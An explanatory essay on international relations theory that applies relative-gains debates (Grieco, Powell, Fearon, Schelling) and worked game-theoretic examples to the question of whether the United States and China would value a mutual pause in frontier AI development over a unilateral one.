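# When an AI lead becomes coercive power, and why fear of a rival's gains depends on it

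## What do relative gains, coercion and restraint mean here?

In international relations, a state is concerned about relative gains when it judges an arrangement partly by how much a rival would gain from it. This concern can lead a government to refuse a deal that would make its own country richer or safer. It arises for frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day, because the United States and China both build such systems and neither wants the other to pull ahead.

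Suppose one of these governments receives two proposals. Under the first, it would halt frontier AI development for a year while its rival continued. Under the second, both governments would halt for the same year on the same terms. Leaving aside what the rival does with the time, the effects at home are the same under either proposal, because the government's companies would delay the same products and its researchers would get the same extra year to study safety. If the government much prefers the joint pause, the reason must be what a year of the rival's progress would do to a country that had stopped.

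Part of that effect could be accidental, because a rival that carried on might lose control of a system whose damage crossed borders. A joint pause would lower that danger more than a solitary one. The other part would be deliberate, since the rival could finish the year with better AI than the government that stopped and might use it to extract concessions. The extra value of a joint pause then depends on what a lead in AI lets a country do to one that has fallen behind.

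Public argument often confuses a joint pause with a unilateral one. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined conversation from March 2026, parodies this confusion. A supporter proposes an agreement that the United States and China could both monitor, and an opponent keeps replying that a unilateral pause would hand China the future. The supporter admits that China might refuse a joint pause, or sign and then cheat. Those are doubts about whether a government would get what it was promised, whereas a government that paused alone could end up worse off even if it got exactly what it was promised.

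Both kinds of pause have been seriously discussed. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a group of states in capping the size of training runs and restricting the riskiest research, while keeping today's safe applications available. In *When AI builds itself*, the AI company Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but that a pause by one laboratory would mostly change who the front-runner is. Governments have gone less far. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported in September that the two countries had agreed to talks, which the White House said would begin by November.

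### Restraint, leads and gains

Unilateral restraint means that one state holds back frontier AI development while its rival continues. Mutual restraint means that both hold back, under a formal agreement or an informal understanding. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses "restraint" differently, for a strategy in which the United States would decide not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if its AI made that easy. A country following such a strategy promises not to abuse its lead but can still build AI as fast as possible, whereas a country that pauses gives up some of its lead.

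Ordinary safety work is not restraint in this sense either, because a state can take precautions without holding anything back. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the United States and China moving on parallel tracks, each advancing the technology and reducing its risks for its own security, whatever the other does.

A frontier AI lead is the margin by which one state's most capable AI systems, and the means to build and run them, exceed a rival's. The means include chips, electricity and skilled people, so a state whose best model only matches its rival's may still lead if it can run many more copies. If only the leader pauses, its lead shrinks and may reverse, and if only the follower pauses, the gap widens. A mutual pause roughly freezes the gap, though each side could still stockpile chips or ideas. One side might also train in secret, and Anthropic notes that the temptation would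 be strong because whoever continues while the others stop could take the lead.

A state's absolute gain is what it gets from an arrangement, and its relative gain is how much more or less it gets than its rival. Suppose two states are considering an agreement to share AI tools for drug discovery, which would be worth 3 to one and 5 to the other. The first state's absolute gain would be 3, and its relative gain would be minus 2. Its relative-gains concern is the weight it gives to the other's 5 when it decides whether to sign. It signs if it gives the 5 no weight, but if it gives it enough, it stays out and forgoes the 3. That can be a reasonable choice, given what the other state might later do with its advantage.

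Some scholars think this vocabulary hides more than it explains. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, an essay for politics students, starts with the things states might fight over, such as territory or access to markets. Two states have to divide these, so a better deal for one is a worse deal for the other. The essay calls any benefit that later flows from the settlement a dividend. That seems right for a disputed border but less so for a pause in AI development, which could spare both countries an accident without dividing anything between them. But a state may profit from a deal today and then lose more than it gained when it next bargains with its rival over a border, because the deal has left the rival stronger.

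States make these calculations under anarchy, which in this field means only that no authority above them enforces agreements. A company whose supplier breaks a contract can go to court, and the court can seize the supplier's assets. A state that has stopped training large models and finds that its rival has not can protest, retaliate or resume training, but it has no higher authority to turn to if the rival uses its new systems against it. Anarchy cannot fully explain why states refuse to cooperate, however, because it is constant while cooperation varies, a criticism made in the same essay.

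### Coercion, deterrence and compellence

Coercion is getting another state to act, or not to act, by threatening to hurt it. The modern idea owes most to Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), he contrasted coercion, which makes someone hand a thing over, with brute force, which simply takes it. Conquest is brute force. An army strong enough to occupy a province can take it without any decision from the government that holds it, but a state that demands the province under threat of bombardment needs that government to give it up. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020), a guide for military practitioners, infers that even a much stronger state can fail to coerce, because the target decides whether to comply.

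A threat works only if the target knows what the coercer wants and believes that complying will spare it the harm. Schelling observed that a victim facing certain death has no choice to make. There must also be a possible bargain in which giving way hurts the target less than the threatened harm would. When these conditions hold, coercion may involve little violence. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards because, Schelling argued, the threat of violence had already made the Danes submit. A state with a lead in AI could likewise coerce others without launching an attack.

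Coercion takes two forms. Deterrence is a threat meant to prevent an act, and compellence, a word Schelling coined, is a threat meant to force one. A state can deter by punishment, threatening pain in response to the act, or by denial, persuading the adversary that the act would fail. Compellence is usually harder, which Schelling attributed in *The Art of Commitment* to timing and to who must move first. A driver can deter an oncoming car by parking across the road, which leaves the other driver to decide whether to crash. To compel the parked driver to move, the oncoming driver must build up so much speed that only the parked driver can prevent a collision.

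A deterrent threat can also stand indefinitely, while a compellent one needs a deadline that allows time to comply, but not so much that compliance becomes unnecessary. Reassuring the target is also harder with compellence. A guard who says "stop or I shoot" shows his good faith every day he holds his fire, but a general who demands that the enemy withdraw a mile cannot easily show that he will not then demand a second. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time.

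This difference affects how much a state should worry about a rival's lead. A state that never planned an attack loses nothing if the rival uses its lead only to deter attacks on its own territory, but it could lose something it now has if the rival demands that it withdraw its troops from an ally's soil by a set date. The difference is less clear when a rival seizes a disputed island and then threatens anyone who tries to retake it. The threat is deterrence, but the rival's neighbour is still worse off.

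### The game of restraint

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, to model two states that each choose either to race towards superintelligence or to pause. There are four possible outcomes, described here from one state's point of view.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | Both pause: the gap between them stays roughly as it was | Only the state pauses: the rival gains ground |
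| **State continues** | Only the rival pauses: the state gains ground | Neither pauses: both race |

Writers on arms races commonly treat such a choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which police separate two suspects and offer each the same terms. If we read the payoffs in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* as years in prison, each suspect serves one year if both keep silent and five if both talk. If only one talks, he goes free and the other serves ten. Talking shortens a suspect's sentence whatever the other does, from one year to none if the other keeps silent and from ten years to five if the other talks. So both talk, and each serves five years instead of the one he would have served if both had kept silent.

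*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI safety scenarios built on classic games, presents arms restraint in this form. A defence minister is negotiating with a rival over lethal autonomous weapons. If both sides accept verified limits, they keep rough parity and a lower risk of accidental escalation. If both accelerate, they enter an expensive and dangerous race. The minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival honours the limits, because that brings a decisive advantage in the air. This advantage is valuable by assumption, so the scenario leaves open whether a lead in AI would be worth as much to its holder.

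The prisoner's dilemma may also be the wrong model of the AI race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports the view of Katzke and Futerman, among others, that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint even to racing ahead alone, and races only for fear that the other will. Katzke and Futerman reason that a race makes great-power war and loss of control so much more likely that winning isn't worth the risk. An agreement is more likely to hold in a trust dilemma, because a state that trusts its partner to comply has no wish to cheat. In both games, though, a state does worse by pausing alone than by pausing with its rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how rivals could verify AI restraint, makes the related point that reciprocal restraint can benefit two rivals even when neither would restrain itself alone.

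A state deciding whether to keep an agreement compares the outcomes within a column of the table, to see whether pausing or continuing is better given what the rival is doing. The value of the rival's restraint is the difference between the two cells in the top row, where the state pauses and only the rival's choice changes. The type of game determines which of those two cells is better for the state, but not by how much.

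Repetition can make cooperation easier in a prisoner's dilemma, because players can punish a betrayal in the next round. The essay on absolute and relative gains warns that if one side can eliminate the other, there may be no next round, and the players are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. A large enough AI lead might change the restraint game in the same way, by removing the trailing side's power to punish.

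### The argument in four claims

The case for valuing a rival's restraint so highly builds on *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991). In that paper, part of a debate with Joseph Grieco, Powell tied the fear of a rival's gains to the usefulness of force. Applied to AI, the case has four claims.

1. A frontier AI lead can be converted into coercive power.
2. The rival could profit by using that power.
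3. The rival's gain is therefore the other state's loss.
4. Mutual restraint is therefore worth much more than unilateral restraint.

Conversion means the steps that turn a technological lead into an ability to coerce. Better models have to produce a weapon or some other means of doing harm, the state has to deploy it, and the target has to believe the threat. A lead that won a single important concession would be enough. It would not have to give the state a decisive strategic advantage, which Patell and Guest define as an ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely.

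The usability of force is how much a state could profit from fighting or threatening to fight, given its chance of success and the losses involved. A state that can hurt a rival may still be foolish to threaten it, because retaliation could do more harm than the prize is worth. When usability is low, a rival's gains from AI make it richer and perhaps a stronger competitor in some markets, but take little from anyone's security. The same gains let the rival demand a larger share of whatever the two states dispute when usability is high.

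How much better mutual restraint is for a state than pausing alone depends on how much coercive power its rival would add during the pause by racing on. The state has little reason on this ground to prefer mutual restraint if the rival could already coerce it and would win the same concessions afterwards, or if the rival would still be too weak to coerce it after a year of racing alone. The difference is greatest when the extra year would let the rival make a profitable threat that it couldn't make before. Shared danger could also make mutual restraint worth far more than pausing alone, even if no lead in AI ever coerced anybody, because an accident in a rival's laboratory can do harm abroad.

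## Why did Powell tie fear of a rival's gains to the use of force?

In the 1980s, American political scientists argued over how far states could cooperate without a government above them. Neoliberal institutionalists thought states could often cooperate, and that international institutions made it easier. Structural realists thought this anarchy made conflict the normal condition of world politics. Much of the argument was about whether a state should mind if its partner gained more than it did. Powell argued that it should mind when the partner could profitably use force against it.

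The institutionalists Robert Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, and Robert Keohane, in *After Hegemony*, both published in 1984, argued that states that expect to deal with each other for a long time can cooperate even where each would cheat in a single encounter. A state that cheats today loses its partner's cooperation tomorrow. The same reasoning applies to the two suspects in the prisoner's dilemma if, after every round, there is a nine in ten chance that they will face the same choice again, and if both talk in every later round once either has talked. Suspects who always keep silent serve one year a round, so each can expect to serve ten years in all. A suspect who talks in the first round goes free that time, but can then expect nine more rounds at five years each, or 45 years. Silence is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is above one in five.

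This works only if there is no known last round. The essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* adds up the sentences from three rounds. Each suspect serves three years if both keep silent throughout and fifteen if both always talk. But if both know the third round is the last, neither can punish the other afterwards, so both talk in it. Nothing they do in the second round can then affect the third, so both talk in the second as well, and by the same reasoning in the first.

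Keohane also gave institutions a large role. In a 1995 article with Lisa Martin, quoted in the essay, he argued that institutions supply information and make commitments more credible. The essay accepts this but raises the question of how it differs from what a realist would say.

Repeated cooperation can discourage cheating, but a state that trusted its partner completely could still worry that the partner was gaining more from the arrangement. Repetition doesn't ease that worry and may make it worse, because a small gap each year adds up over twenty years.

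### Grieco's formula

Joseph Grieco made the worry central in a 1988 article, "Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation". He argued that because nobody protects states from each other, a state's first aim in any relationship is to stop others from improving their relative capabilities. It will therefore turn down an arrangement that would bring it large absolute gains if it thinks its partners will gain more. Grieco called such states "defensive positionalists", meaning they care more about keeping their position relative to others than about getting richer.

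He also wrote the idea down as a utility function, a formula for how much a state values an outcome:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between the two payoffs. If k were zero, the state would care only about its own payoff. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies.

In the earlier example of an agreement to share AI tools for drug discovery, one state would gain 3 and the other 5. The first state's utility is 3 − 2k. If k is 0.5, the agreement is worth 2 to the first state, so it signs. It refuses if k is above 1.5. If k is 2, for example, the agreement is worth −1 to it, and it refuses even though signing would leave it 3 better off.

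Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, tried Grieco's formula on a more lopsided bargain, in which a state expects 25 units and its partner 60. With k at 0.7, the state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so it cooperates. But Grieco had also said in words that a state refuses when its partner gains more, and here the partner gains more than twice as much. Lieshout concluded that k, which Grieco had introduced to show why cooperation is hard, could make it easier than the verbal rule allowed. The formula also predicts cooperation when the gap is only a unit or so, unless k is very large. The criticism is fair, but the formula is surely more believable than the verbal rule, since few governments would give up a large benefit because a partner got slightly more.

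The formula also adds any gap in the state's own favour to its utility. With k at 1, the state would therefore welcome an arrangement in which it lost 1 and its rival lost 5, because −1 plus a gap of 4 comes to 3. Accepting a loss in order to inflict a larger one is hard to reconcile with the word "defensive".

Lieshout's more important complaint was that Grieco left out the status quo. Whether a deal is worth having depends on what will happen without it. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will rightly join an alliance even if its ally gains far more. Likewise, a state that would gain more than its partner should still stay out if its present situation is better than the one on offer.

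Neither correction explains where k comes from. Grieco explained the worry by saying that today's friend might be tomorrow's enemy in war, and he expected k to be larger towards a long-standing adversary than towards an ally. But the formula has no term for war or for an enemy. Unless an observer can work out k in advance, they can only infer it from the state's decision, calling it high if the state refuses an unequal deal and low if it signs, which doesn't explain the decision.

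Economists assume that a firm maximises profit whether it has a hundred competitors or none. They attribute a monopolist's higher prices to its market, not to a stronger desire for profit. The essay on absolute and relative gains credits Powell with pointing out that scholars of international relations had borrowed the economists' methods but not this habit. One camp assumed that states want absolute gains and the other that they want relative gains, and they argued over which assumption was right, though evidence about what states do could not easily settle the question.

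### Powell's reply

In his 1991 model, Powell assumed that all states want the same thing and varied the constraints they face. Each state cares only about its own payoff, so it would ignore a rival's gains if they could never affect that payoff. Those gains can matter because the two states will meet again and might then fight.

Powell's argument has two periods. In the first, the states can make a deal that benefits both but may benefit one more. The state that gains more becomes relatively stronger, and so more likely to win a fight in the second period. Before agreeing, the other state must consider whether its partner would then do better by fighting than by leaving things as they are. If the expected losses from fighting are low enough to make force a realistic option, the partner may do better by fighting, and the state that would fall behind then refuses an unequal deal to protect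 its own later payoff. The states can still make the unequal deal if those losses are high enough that fighting isn't worthwhile, because the partner would then have no use for its extra strength against the other state.

States that behave as realists expect can therefore have the same preferences as states that behave as institutionalists expect, and anarchy is the same in both cases. Powell presented many of the differences between the two schools as special cases of one model.

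### An illustration with a prize of 100

In this example, whose numbers are not Powell's, states A and B will later divide a prize worth 100, such as a disputed region. As things stand, each will get half. If they fought over it now, each would have a 50 percent chance of taking it all. Before dividing it, they can make a deal that gives A 20 and B 10. Every point by which A's gain exceeds B's adds two percentage points to A's chance of winning a fight, so this deal would raise that chance to 70 percent.

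Suppose each side would lose 30 by fighting. After the deal, A could expect 70 from a war on average, or 40 after subtracting that loss, which is less than the 50 it gets by dividing the prize peacefully. A therefore has no reason to fight, so B wouldn't believe a threat, and they split the prize evenly. B ends up with 60, its half plus the 10 from the deal. It would have had 50 without the deal, so it signs even though A gains twice as much from it.

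Now suppose each side would lose only 5 by fighting. After the deal, A could expect 70 − 5 = 65 from a war, which is better than 50. If A attacks, B can expect 30 − 5 = 25 from the war, plus the 10 it gained earlier, or 35 in all. B might instead avoid a war by conceding part of its half. A would accept no less than 65 and B no less than 25, the amounts they could expect from fighting, so they would bargain over the remaining 10. B would keep between 25 and 35 of the prize and, with its earlier gain, end with between 35 and 45. All of these results are worse for B than 50, so it refuses the deal.

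A deal that gives each side 15 produces the same total benefit but leaves the odds of winning a war at 50 percent. War would then be worth 20 to A if fighting reduces its payoff by 30, and 45 if fighting reduces it by 5. In both cases A prefers to keep its half of the prize, which is worth 50. With the 15 from the deal, each side ends with 65.

| Deal | Cost of fighting, each side | What A expects from war | What B ends with if it signs | B's choice (50 without a deal) |
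|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 20, B 10 | 30 | 40 | 60 | Signs |
| A 20, B 10 | 5 | 65 | 35 after war, 35 to 45 after conceding | Refuses |
| 15 each | 30 | 20 | 65 | Signs |
| 15 each | 5 | 45 | 65 | Signs |

Powell (1996) applied similar reasoning to war, relating its danger to the mismatch between the division of benefits between states and the distribution of power. When the mismatch is small, a state would gain too little by force to make up for its losses in the fighting. In the illustration, there is no mismatch before the unequal deal, because the odds and the division of the prize are both even. The deal moves the odds to 70–30 while the division stays at 50–50, so A could gain 20 by force. A will use force if it would lose less than 20 in the fighting.

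B can therefore accept some inequality even when the cost of fighting is low. A deal that gave A 16 and B 14 would raise A's chance of winning to only 54 percent. At a cost of 5, A would expect 49 from a war, just short of its half, so B could safely sign. B might also sign a deal that it knew would expose it to coercion, if the deal was generous enough. If A got 40 and B got 30, the gap and the later threat would be the same as in the 20–10 deal, but B would finish with at least 55. As in Lieshout's point about the status quo, B compares what it would have after signing with what it would have had otherwise.

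For costs between 5 and 30, whether to sign can be less clear. If fighting cost each side 15, A could still gain by threatening to fight, and B might end with anything from 25 to 55, depending on the settlement it could get. A government in B's position might therefore sign only if it expected to bargain well.

Low losses from war would also not be enough to make A fight. If each point of the gap had added 0.4 percentage points to A's chance of winning instead of two, the 20–10 deal would have raised that chance to 54 percent, and A again would not have fought, even if fighting subtracted only 5 from its payoff. Fear of a rival's gains from AI likewise depends both on how well those gains convert into military advantage and on how usable force is.

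When B refuses the deal, A loses too. If they could sign the 20–10 deal and still divide the prize evenly, A would finish with 70 instead of 50, so it would gladly promise not to exploit its advantage. But once A has its 20, it does better by breaking that promise, which no court will enforce. Scholars call this a commitment problem. A could solve it by giving B 5 of its 20 in advance, so that each gains 15. That may be easy if the gains are money, but much harder if they are skills or technical knowledge.

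The refusal leaves the two states 30 points worse off in total, without a war. There would also have been no war if B had signed and then conceded. The political scientist James Fearon modeled bargaining over territory in which each settlement affects the states' bargaining strength in the next. One state's holdings shrink through a series of small concessions, a pattern that Schelling had called salami tactics. War never breaks out if, among other conditions, neither side likes risk for its own sake and the states can divide the territory as finely as they wish. So a long peace is poor evidence that relative gains did not matter, because the weaker side may have been making concessions throughout.

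The illustration assumes that neither side can change its military strength except through the deal. James Morrow argued against Powell that a state falling behind could spend more on arms instead of rejecting the deal. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, lets states choose how heavily to arm.

### A concern to be explained

Suppose a historian who knew about the 20–10 deal and B's decision, but not the cost of fighting, used Grieco's formula to estimate B's k. When fighting costs 30, signing leaves B 10 better off, which is exactly its own gain from the deal, so B behaves like a state with a k of zero. When fighting costs 5, signing would leave B between 5 and 15 worse off than refusing. The formula values the deal at 10 − 10k, so B behaves like a state with a k between 1.5 and 2.5. The historian might conclude that B had come to care more about A's larger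 gain, when only the cost of fighting had changed.

Powell (1994) suggested in a note that Grieco's formula might be a reduced form, a shorthand that gives the result of a longer calculation without showing it. The note appears in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, a review of two collections of essays from the debate. Powell doubted that Grieco saw the formula this way, because Grieco wrote as if every state's utility had to include a term for relative gains. Powell replied that this can be true of one model without being true of all of them.

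Even as shorthand, a fixed k would mislead. When using force costs 5, the 16–14 deal leaves B the full 14 better off, as if k were zero, but the 20–10 deal leaves B worse off, as if k were at least 1.5. A k of 2 would predict both decisions correctly, but it would put the value of the 16–14 deal to B at only 10. A slightly larger gap harms B only if it takes A past the point where A could profit from a threat.

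The quarrel had also blurred the distinction between what a state wants and what it does. Powell separated preferences over outcomes from preferences over actions. The two are easy to confuse in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because confessing is better for a suspect whatever the other does, so knowing what he wants is enough to predict his choice. In most other games, a player's best action depends on what it expects the other to do. In the illustration, B always wants as much as it can get, but whether it signs depends on what it expects A to do. Powell added that the distinction should not be pushed too far, because the outcome of one game may be a policy choice within a larger one.

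According to the essay on absolute and relative gains, Powell argued in his 1994 review that both schools mistook an effect for a cause. How much a state cares about relative gains results from its security environment, so a theory should explain that concern rather than assume it. The concern depends especially on the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe, and on the offence-defence balance, which is how much easier it is to attack than to defend. If a new weapon made attack much easier, states might reject deals they would once have signed, even if they were no more hostile than before.

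Observers can check this when war becomes ruinous to fight. On Powell's account, a state's concern about its rival's gains should then fade, even if the two governments dislike each other as much as ever, whereas a concern that reflects a fixed attitude to the rival should persist. A defender of Grieco could reasonably reply that k itself falls as war becomes more damaging, but the defender would then be accepting Powell's main point, because k would depend on how usable force is.

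In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), an exchange in the *American Political Science Review*, Grieco called Powell's model constructive but objected that it left out other reasons states might be sensitive to relative gains. Powell replied by discussing what scholars gain from different assumptions about preferences and constraints.

Powell's reasoning would extend easily to some other sources of this fear. If a richer partner could dictate terms by cutting off trade, a state would have the same reason to fear a gap, with losses from a trade war replacing losses from fighting. But a government might also refuse the 20–10 deal simply because it hated to come second, even if A had no means of hurting it. Grieco's formula would then describe what that government wants better than Powell's model. Neither model shows how common such governments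 are. Concern about relative gains may also depend on the number of rivals, since Snidal (1991) found in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that it weakens when more than two states compete.

### Are all gains relative?

R. Harrison Wagner, a political scientist at the University of Texas, thought the distinction between absolute and relative gains was confused. According to the essay, he objected that states can divide anything important enough to fight over, so all gains in bargaining over it are relative, and it makes no sense to ask which kind a state prefers.

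The essay's example is the 1993 agreement between China and India on their disputed border. It confirmed a line that China had largely imposed after the 1962 war. China kept what it held and India got less than it wanted, so the agreement was a relative loss for India, regardless of any goodwill that followed.

Wagner is right about the prize of 100, since B's share falls to 35 if A's rises from 50 to 65. His objection also applies to part of the earlier deal, because once the two states have agreed to create a benefit of 30, choosing between 20–10 and 15–15 only decides how they divide it. But the 30 does not exist unless they agree, so both can gain by agreeing. Both could also do better by settling over the prize than by fighting, since a war in which each side lost 5 would leave only 90 between them.

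The border agreement was a loss for India relative to the territory it claimed, but it may still have left India better off than no agreement would have, since the alternative might have been the same line with more soldiers along it. Both comparisons are valid, but the second matters more to a government deciding whether to sign.

Wagner's objection leaves Powell's question open, and his own theory suggests how a deal today could reduce a state's share of something else tomorrow. Miller's *War and the State* (2025), a student guide to Wagner's 2007 book of the same name, explains that Wagner treated violence as a way of changing what each side expects to get if they fail to agree. In the illustration, when fighting costs 5, A could expect 45 from a failed negotiation before the unequal deal and 65 after it. B would have to take a possible attack into account when bargaining, even if A never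 attacked.

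## How usable must force be before cooperation fails?

In the illustration with a prize of 100, B could only accept or refuse a deal that made A stronger. In Fearon's 2018 model, states can also buy weapons to deter an attack. Each period, say a year, two states decide how much to arm and whether to attack. Whether they can stay at peace depends on what an attacker could win, what it would lose by fighting and how easy it is to attack.

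Each state has an income of 1 a year. It spends a share *a* on arms and lives on the rest. The two states also dispute issues, perhaps fishing rights or the rules of trade, with a combined value of γ a year. If neither attacks, they bargain over these issues, and the better-armed state gets more. Equally armed states split the value equally, so each ends the year with 1 − a + γ/2. A war permanently eliminates the loser. The winner keeps its own income, no longer needs arms, takes all of γ and gains the loser's territory, which is worth μ a year to it. Its yearly total is reduced by c, the cost of the war spread over the years that follow.

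### Leverage and elimination

If neither state can conquer the other, arms affect only how they divide the disputed issues. Each is still tempted to arm, because a state with a few weapons gets a better division than an unarmed rival. Fearon's first result is that the two can nevertheless cooperate fully and keep no arms if they are patient, meaning that they care nearly as much about later years as about this one.

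A small example shows why. The numbers here and in the later calculations with this model are illustrative and not Fearon's. Let γ be 0.4, and let the states divide it in proportion to their arms. Two disarmed states get 1.2 each a year. A state that secretly buys a few weapons takes the whole 0.4 and gets almost 1.4, but only for one year. Its rival then arms too, and each spends 0.1 a year on arms to keep the same half share as before, which leaves it with 1.1. Compared with staying disarmed, the cheater gains 0.2 once and then loses 0.1 every year. A state gains from cheating overall only if it values next year's payoff at less than two-thirds of this year's.

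The threat of losing future cooperation works here because the victim can rearm the next year. It would also work against a state whose AI lead only won it better terms in trade talks, provided the other state could respond before its losses mounted. The threat would fail against a leader that its rival could never catch, or one that could eliminate its rival.

### The war constraint

Once conquest is possible, a state that arms against a disarmed rival is certain to win, and would then have 1 + γ + μ − c a year instead of 1 + γ/2. For patient states, full disarmament therefore fails whenever c is less than μ + γ/2. If γ is 0.4 and μ is 0.5, disarmament is safe only if war reduces the winner's yearly payoff by at least 0.7.

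If war costs less than that, each state must keep enough arms to make an attack unattractive. Fearon calls this requirement the war constraint. For patient states it is

1 − a + γ/2 ≥ p(1, a) × (γ − c + 1 + μ)

The left side is what a state gets each year from an armed peace. The right side is what it would get each year from victory, multiplied by its chance of winning. The term p(1, a) is the chance that an attacker spending its whole income on arms defeats a defender that has spent only *a*. A patient state would give up a year's income for a prize that lasted forever, and the defender would not have time to respond.

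The attacker's chance of winning depends on m, the offence's advantage, through the formula p(1, a) = 1/(1 + a/m). When m is 1, equal forces give each side an even chance. When m is 0.25, the attacker needs four times the defender's arms for even odds.

With γ at 0.4, μ at 0.5 and c at 0.3, victory is worth 1.6 a year and peace is worth 1.2 − a. The table gives the smallest share of income each state must spend on arms to keep the peace, first at that cost of war and then at twice that cost.

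| Offensive advantage (m) | Arms an attacker needs for even odds | Least safe arms if c = 0.3 | Least safe arms if c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 times the defender's | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 4 times | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | Twice | No level keeps the peace | 0.08 |

At the lower cost of war, peace fails once m passes 0.4. Defence still has a large advantage at that point, since an attacker needs two and a half times the defender's arms for an even chance of winning. But a state that keeps modest forces can still face a rival that suddenly arms to the limit.

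Deterrence can also hold when an attack would probably succeed. When m is 0.1 and each side spends 0.04, an attacker that armed fully would win about 73 percent of the time. It stays at peace because it already lives comfortably and would risk losing all of that by attacking.

That comfort shrinks as the states arm. The required spending more than triples between m = 0.25 and m = 0.4, because whenever one state adds arms, peace becomes less valuable to it, so its neighbour needs more arms to deter it. Fearon describes this as a feedback loop and contrasts it with the usual security dilemma, which arises because peaceful states are unsure of each other's aims. In his model, states can know each other's aims perfectly and still waste money on weapons.

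Spending too much on arms can even lead to war. With m at 0.25 and c at 0.3, two states that each spent more than about 0.83 of their income on arms would rather gamble on war than keep paying. Germany's rearmament before the Second World War created a somewhat similar pressure. Its military spending rose from 1 percent of national product in 1933 to 20 percent by 1938, and the historian Adam Tooze concluded that the preparations had themselves made war the logical next step. The example is imperfect because Hitler was arming for conquest from the start.

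The last column supports Powell's view that the cost of fighting matters as much as the odds of winning. Doubling c restores peace at m = 0.5 with very little spending, and at a cost of 0.7 the states could disarm completely no matter how easy it was to attack. Cooperation fails in this model when attack is fairly easy and the cost of fighting is low enough to make victory worthwhile. The thresholds aren't estimates for real countries, because nobody has measured γ or μ for the United States and China.

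### Why an easier attack can leave states better off

Fearon concentrated on when peace is possible. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, first posted in 2021, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe extended his model to cases where peace isn't possible. They found that as attack becomes easier, the two states' combined welfare falls until neither offence nor defence has much of an edge, and then rises.

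The fall comes from the growing cost of deterrence, as in the table. The later rise has two causes. First, weapons add most to a state's chance of winning when offence and defence are evenly matched. If offence has a huge advantage, striking first matters more than having a slightly larger army, so states put less of their income into the war. Second, wars become shorter. Bressler and colleagues treat a war as a series of operations, each of which either decides it or ends in stalemate. On their assumptions, a war takes an average of two operations when offence and defence are balanced, about 1.1 when offence has a ten-to-one advantage, and 11 when defence does.

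In the calculation above, armed peace at m = 0.4 leaves each state with 0.8 a year, a third less than if both could disarm. Suppose a new weapon makes attack much easier and, by shortening wars, cuts c from 0.3 to 0.2. War would then eliminate one state and leave the other with 1.7 a year and no rival to arm against. With even odds of winning, each state could expect 0.85 a year from war, slightly more than it gets from peace.

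Bressler and colleagues find examples in the unification of China and Japan. Siege engines and large permanent armies helped the state of Qin conquer its rivals in nine years (230 to 221 BC), after more than two centuries of war. They also compare Napoleon's campaigns against Austria and Russia. In 1805 he marched on Austria with his existing army of 210,000 men and occupied Vienna in just over two months. Russia was harder to attack because the distances were greater and the land was too poor to feed his troops, so he spent months assembling 685,000 men for the 1812 invasion, and lost most of them.

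The argument works better for historians looking back on a unified country than for a government deciding whether to fear a rival. A state that expects to lose gets no benefit from the peace that follows its elimination. The 0.85 is the average of 1.7 and zero at even odds, and a large lead in AI would remove those even odds. Bressler and colleagues also warn that leaders have often expected quick victories and got long wars instead, as Germany did in the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq did in Iran in 1980. They prefer voluntary federation to conquest, and high defensive advantage to either.

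Making attack easier brings a state no gains if even certain victory would leave it worse off. Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic victory condition, and when states choose their arms freely, disarmament fails if it is not met. Bressler and colleagues suggest that nuclear weapons may already satisfy the condition for much of the world. If so, AI-enabled weapons that favoured the attacker would still not make attack worthwhile, provided the victim could retaliate after being hit.

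Whether AI would raise m is also uncertain. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both, extra investment by the two sides favours offence at first and defence once investment is high enough. If AI mainly lets states do more of what they already do, it might make attack easier for some years and then harder.

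### Arming instead of refusing

The war constraint explains why a state should fear attack, but a state that fears attack can still accept a profitable deal and spend part of the proceeds on its own defence. Morrow (1997) used this point against the relative-gains argument in *When Do “Relative Gains” Impede Trade?*, reasoning that a state is better off trading as long as it doesn't have to spend its entire gain from trade on the military.

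In the earlier deal, A gained 20 and B gained 10, and A's larger gain automatically made it stronger. If A instead has to buy its strength and spends a tenth of its gain, or 2, on new weapons, B can match that by spending 2 of its own and keep the other 8. At that rate, A would have to gain ten times as much as B before matching it used up B's whole gain. In the 20–10 deal, that would happen only if A spent half its gain on arms. Morrow concluded that concern about relative gains should not block trade even between rivals, unless the division is very unequal or the states spend a large fraction of their gains on weapons.

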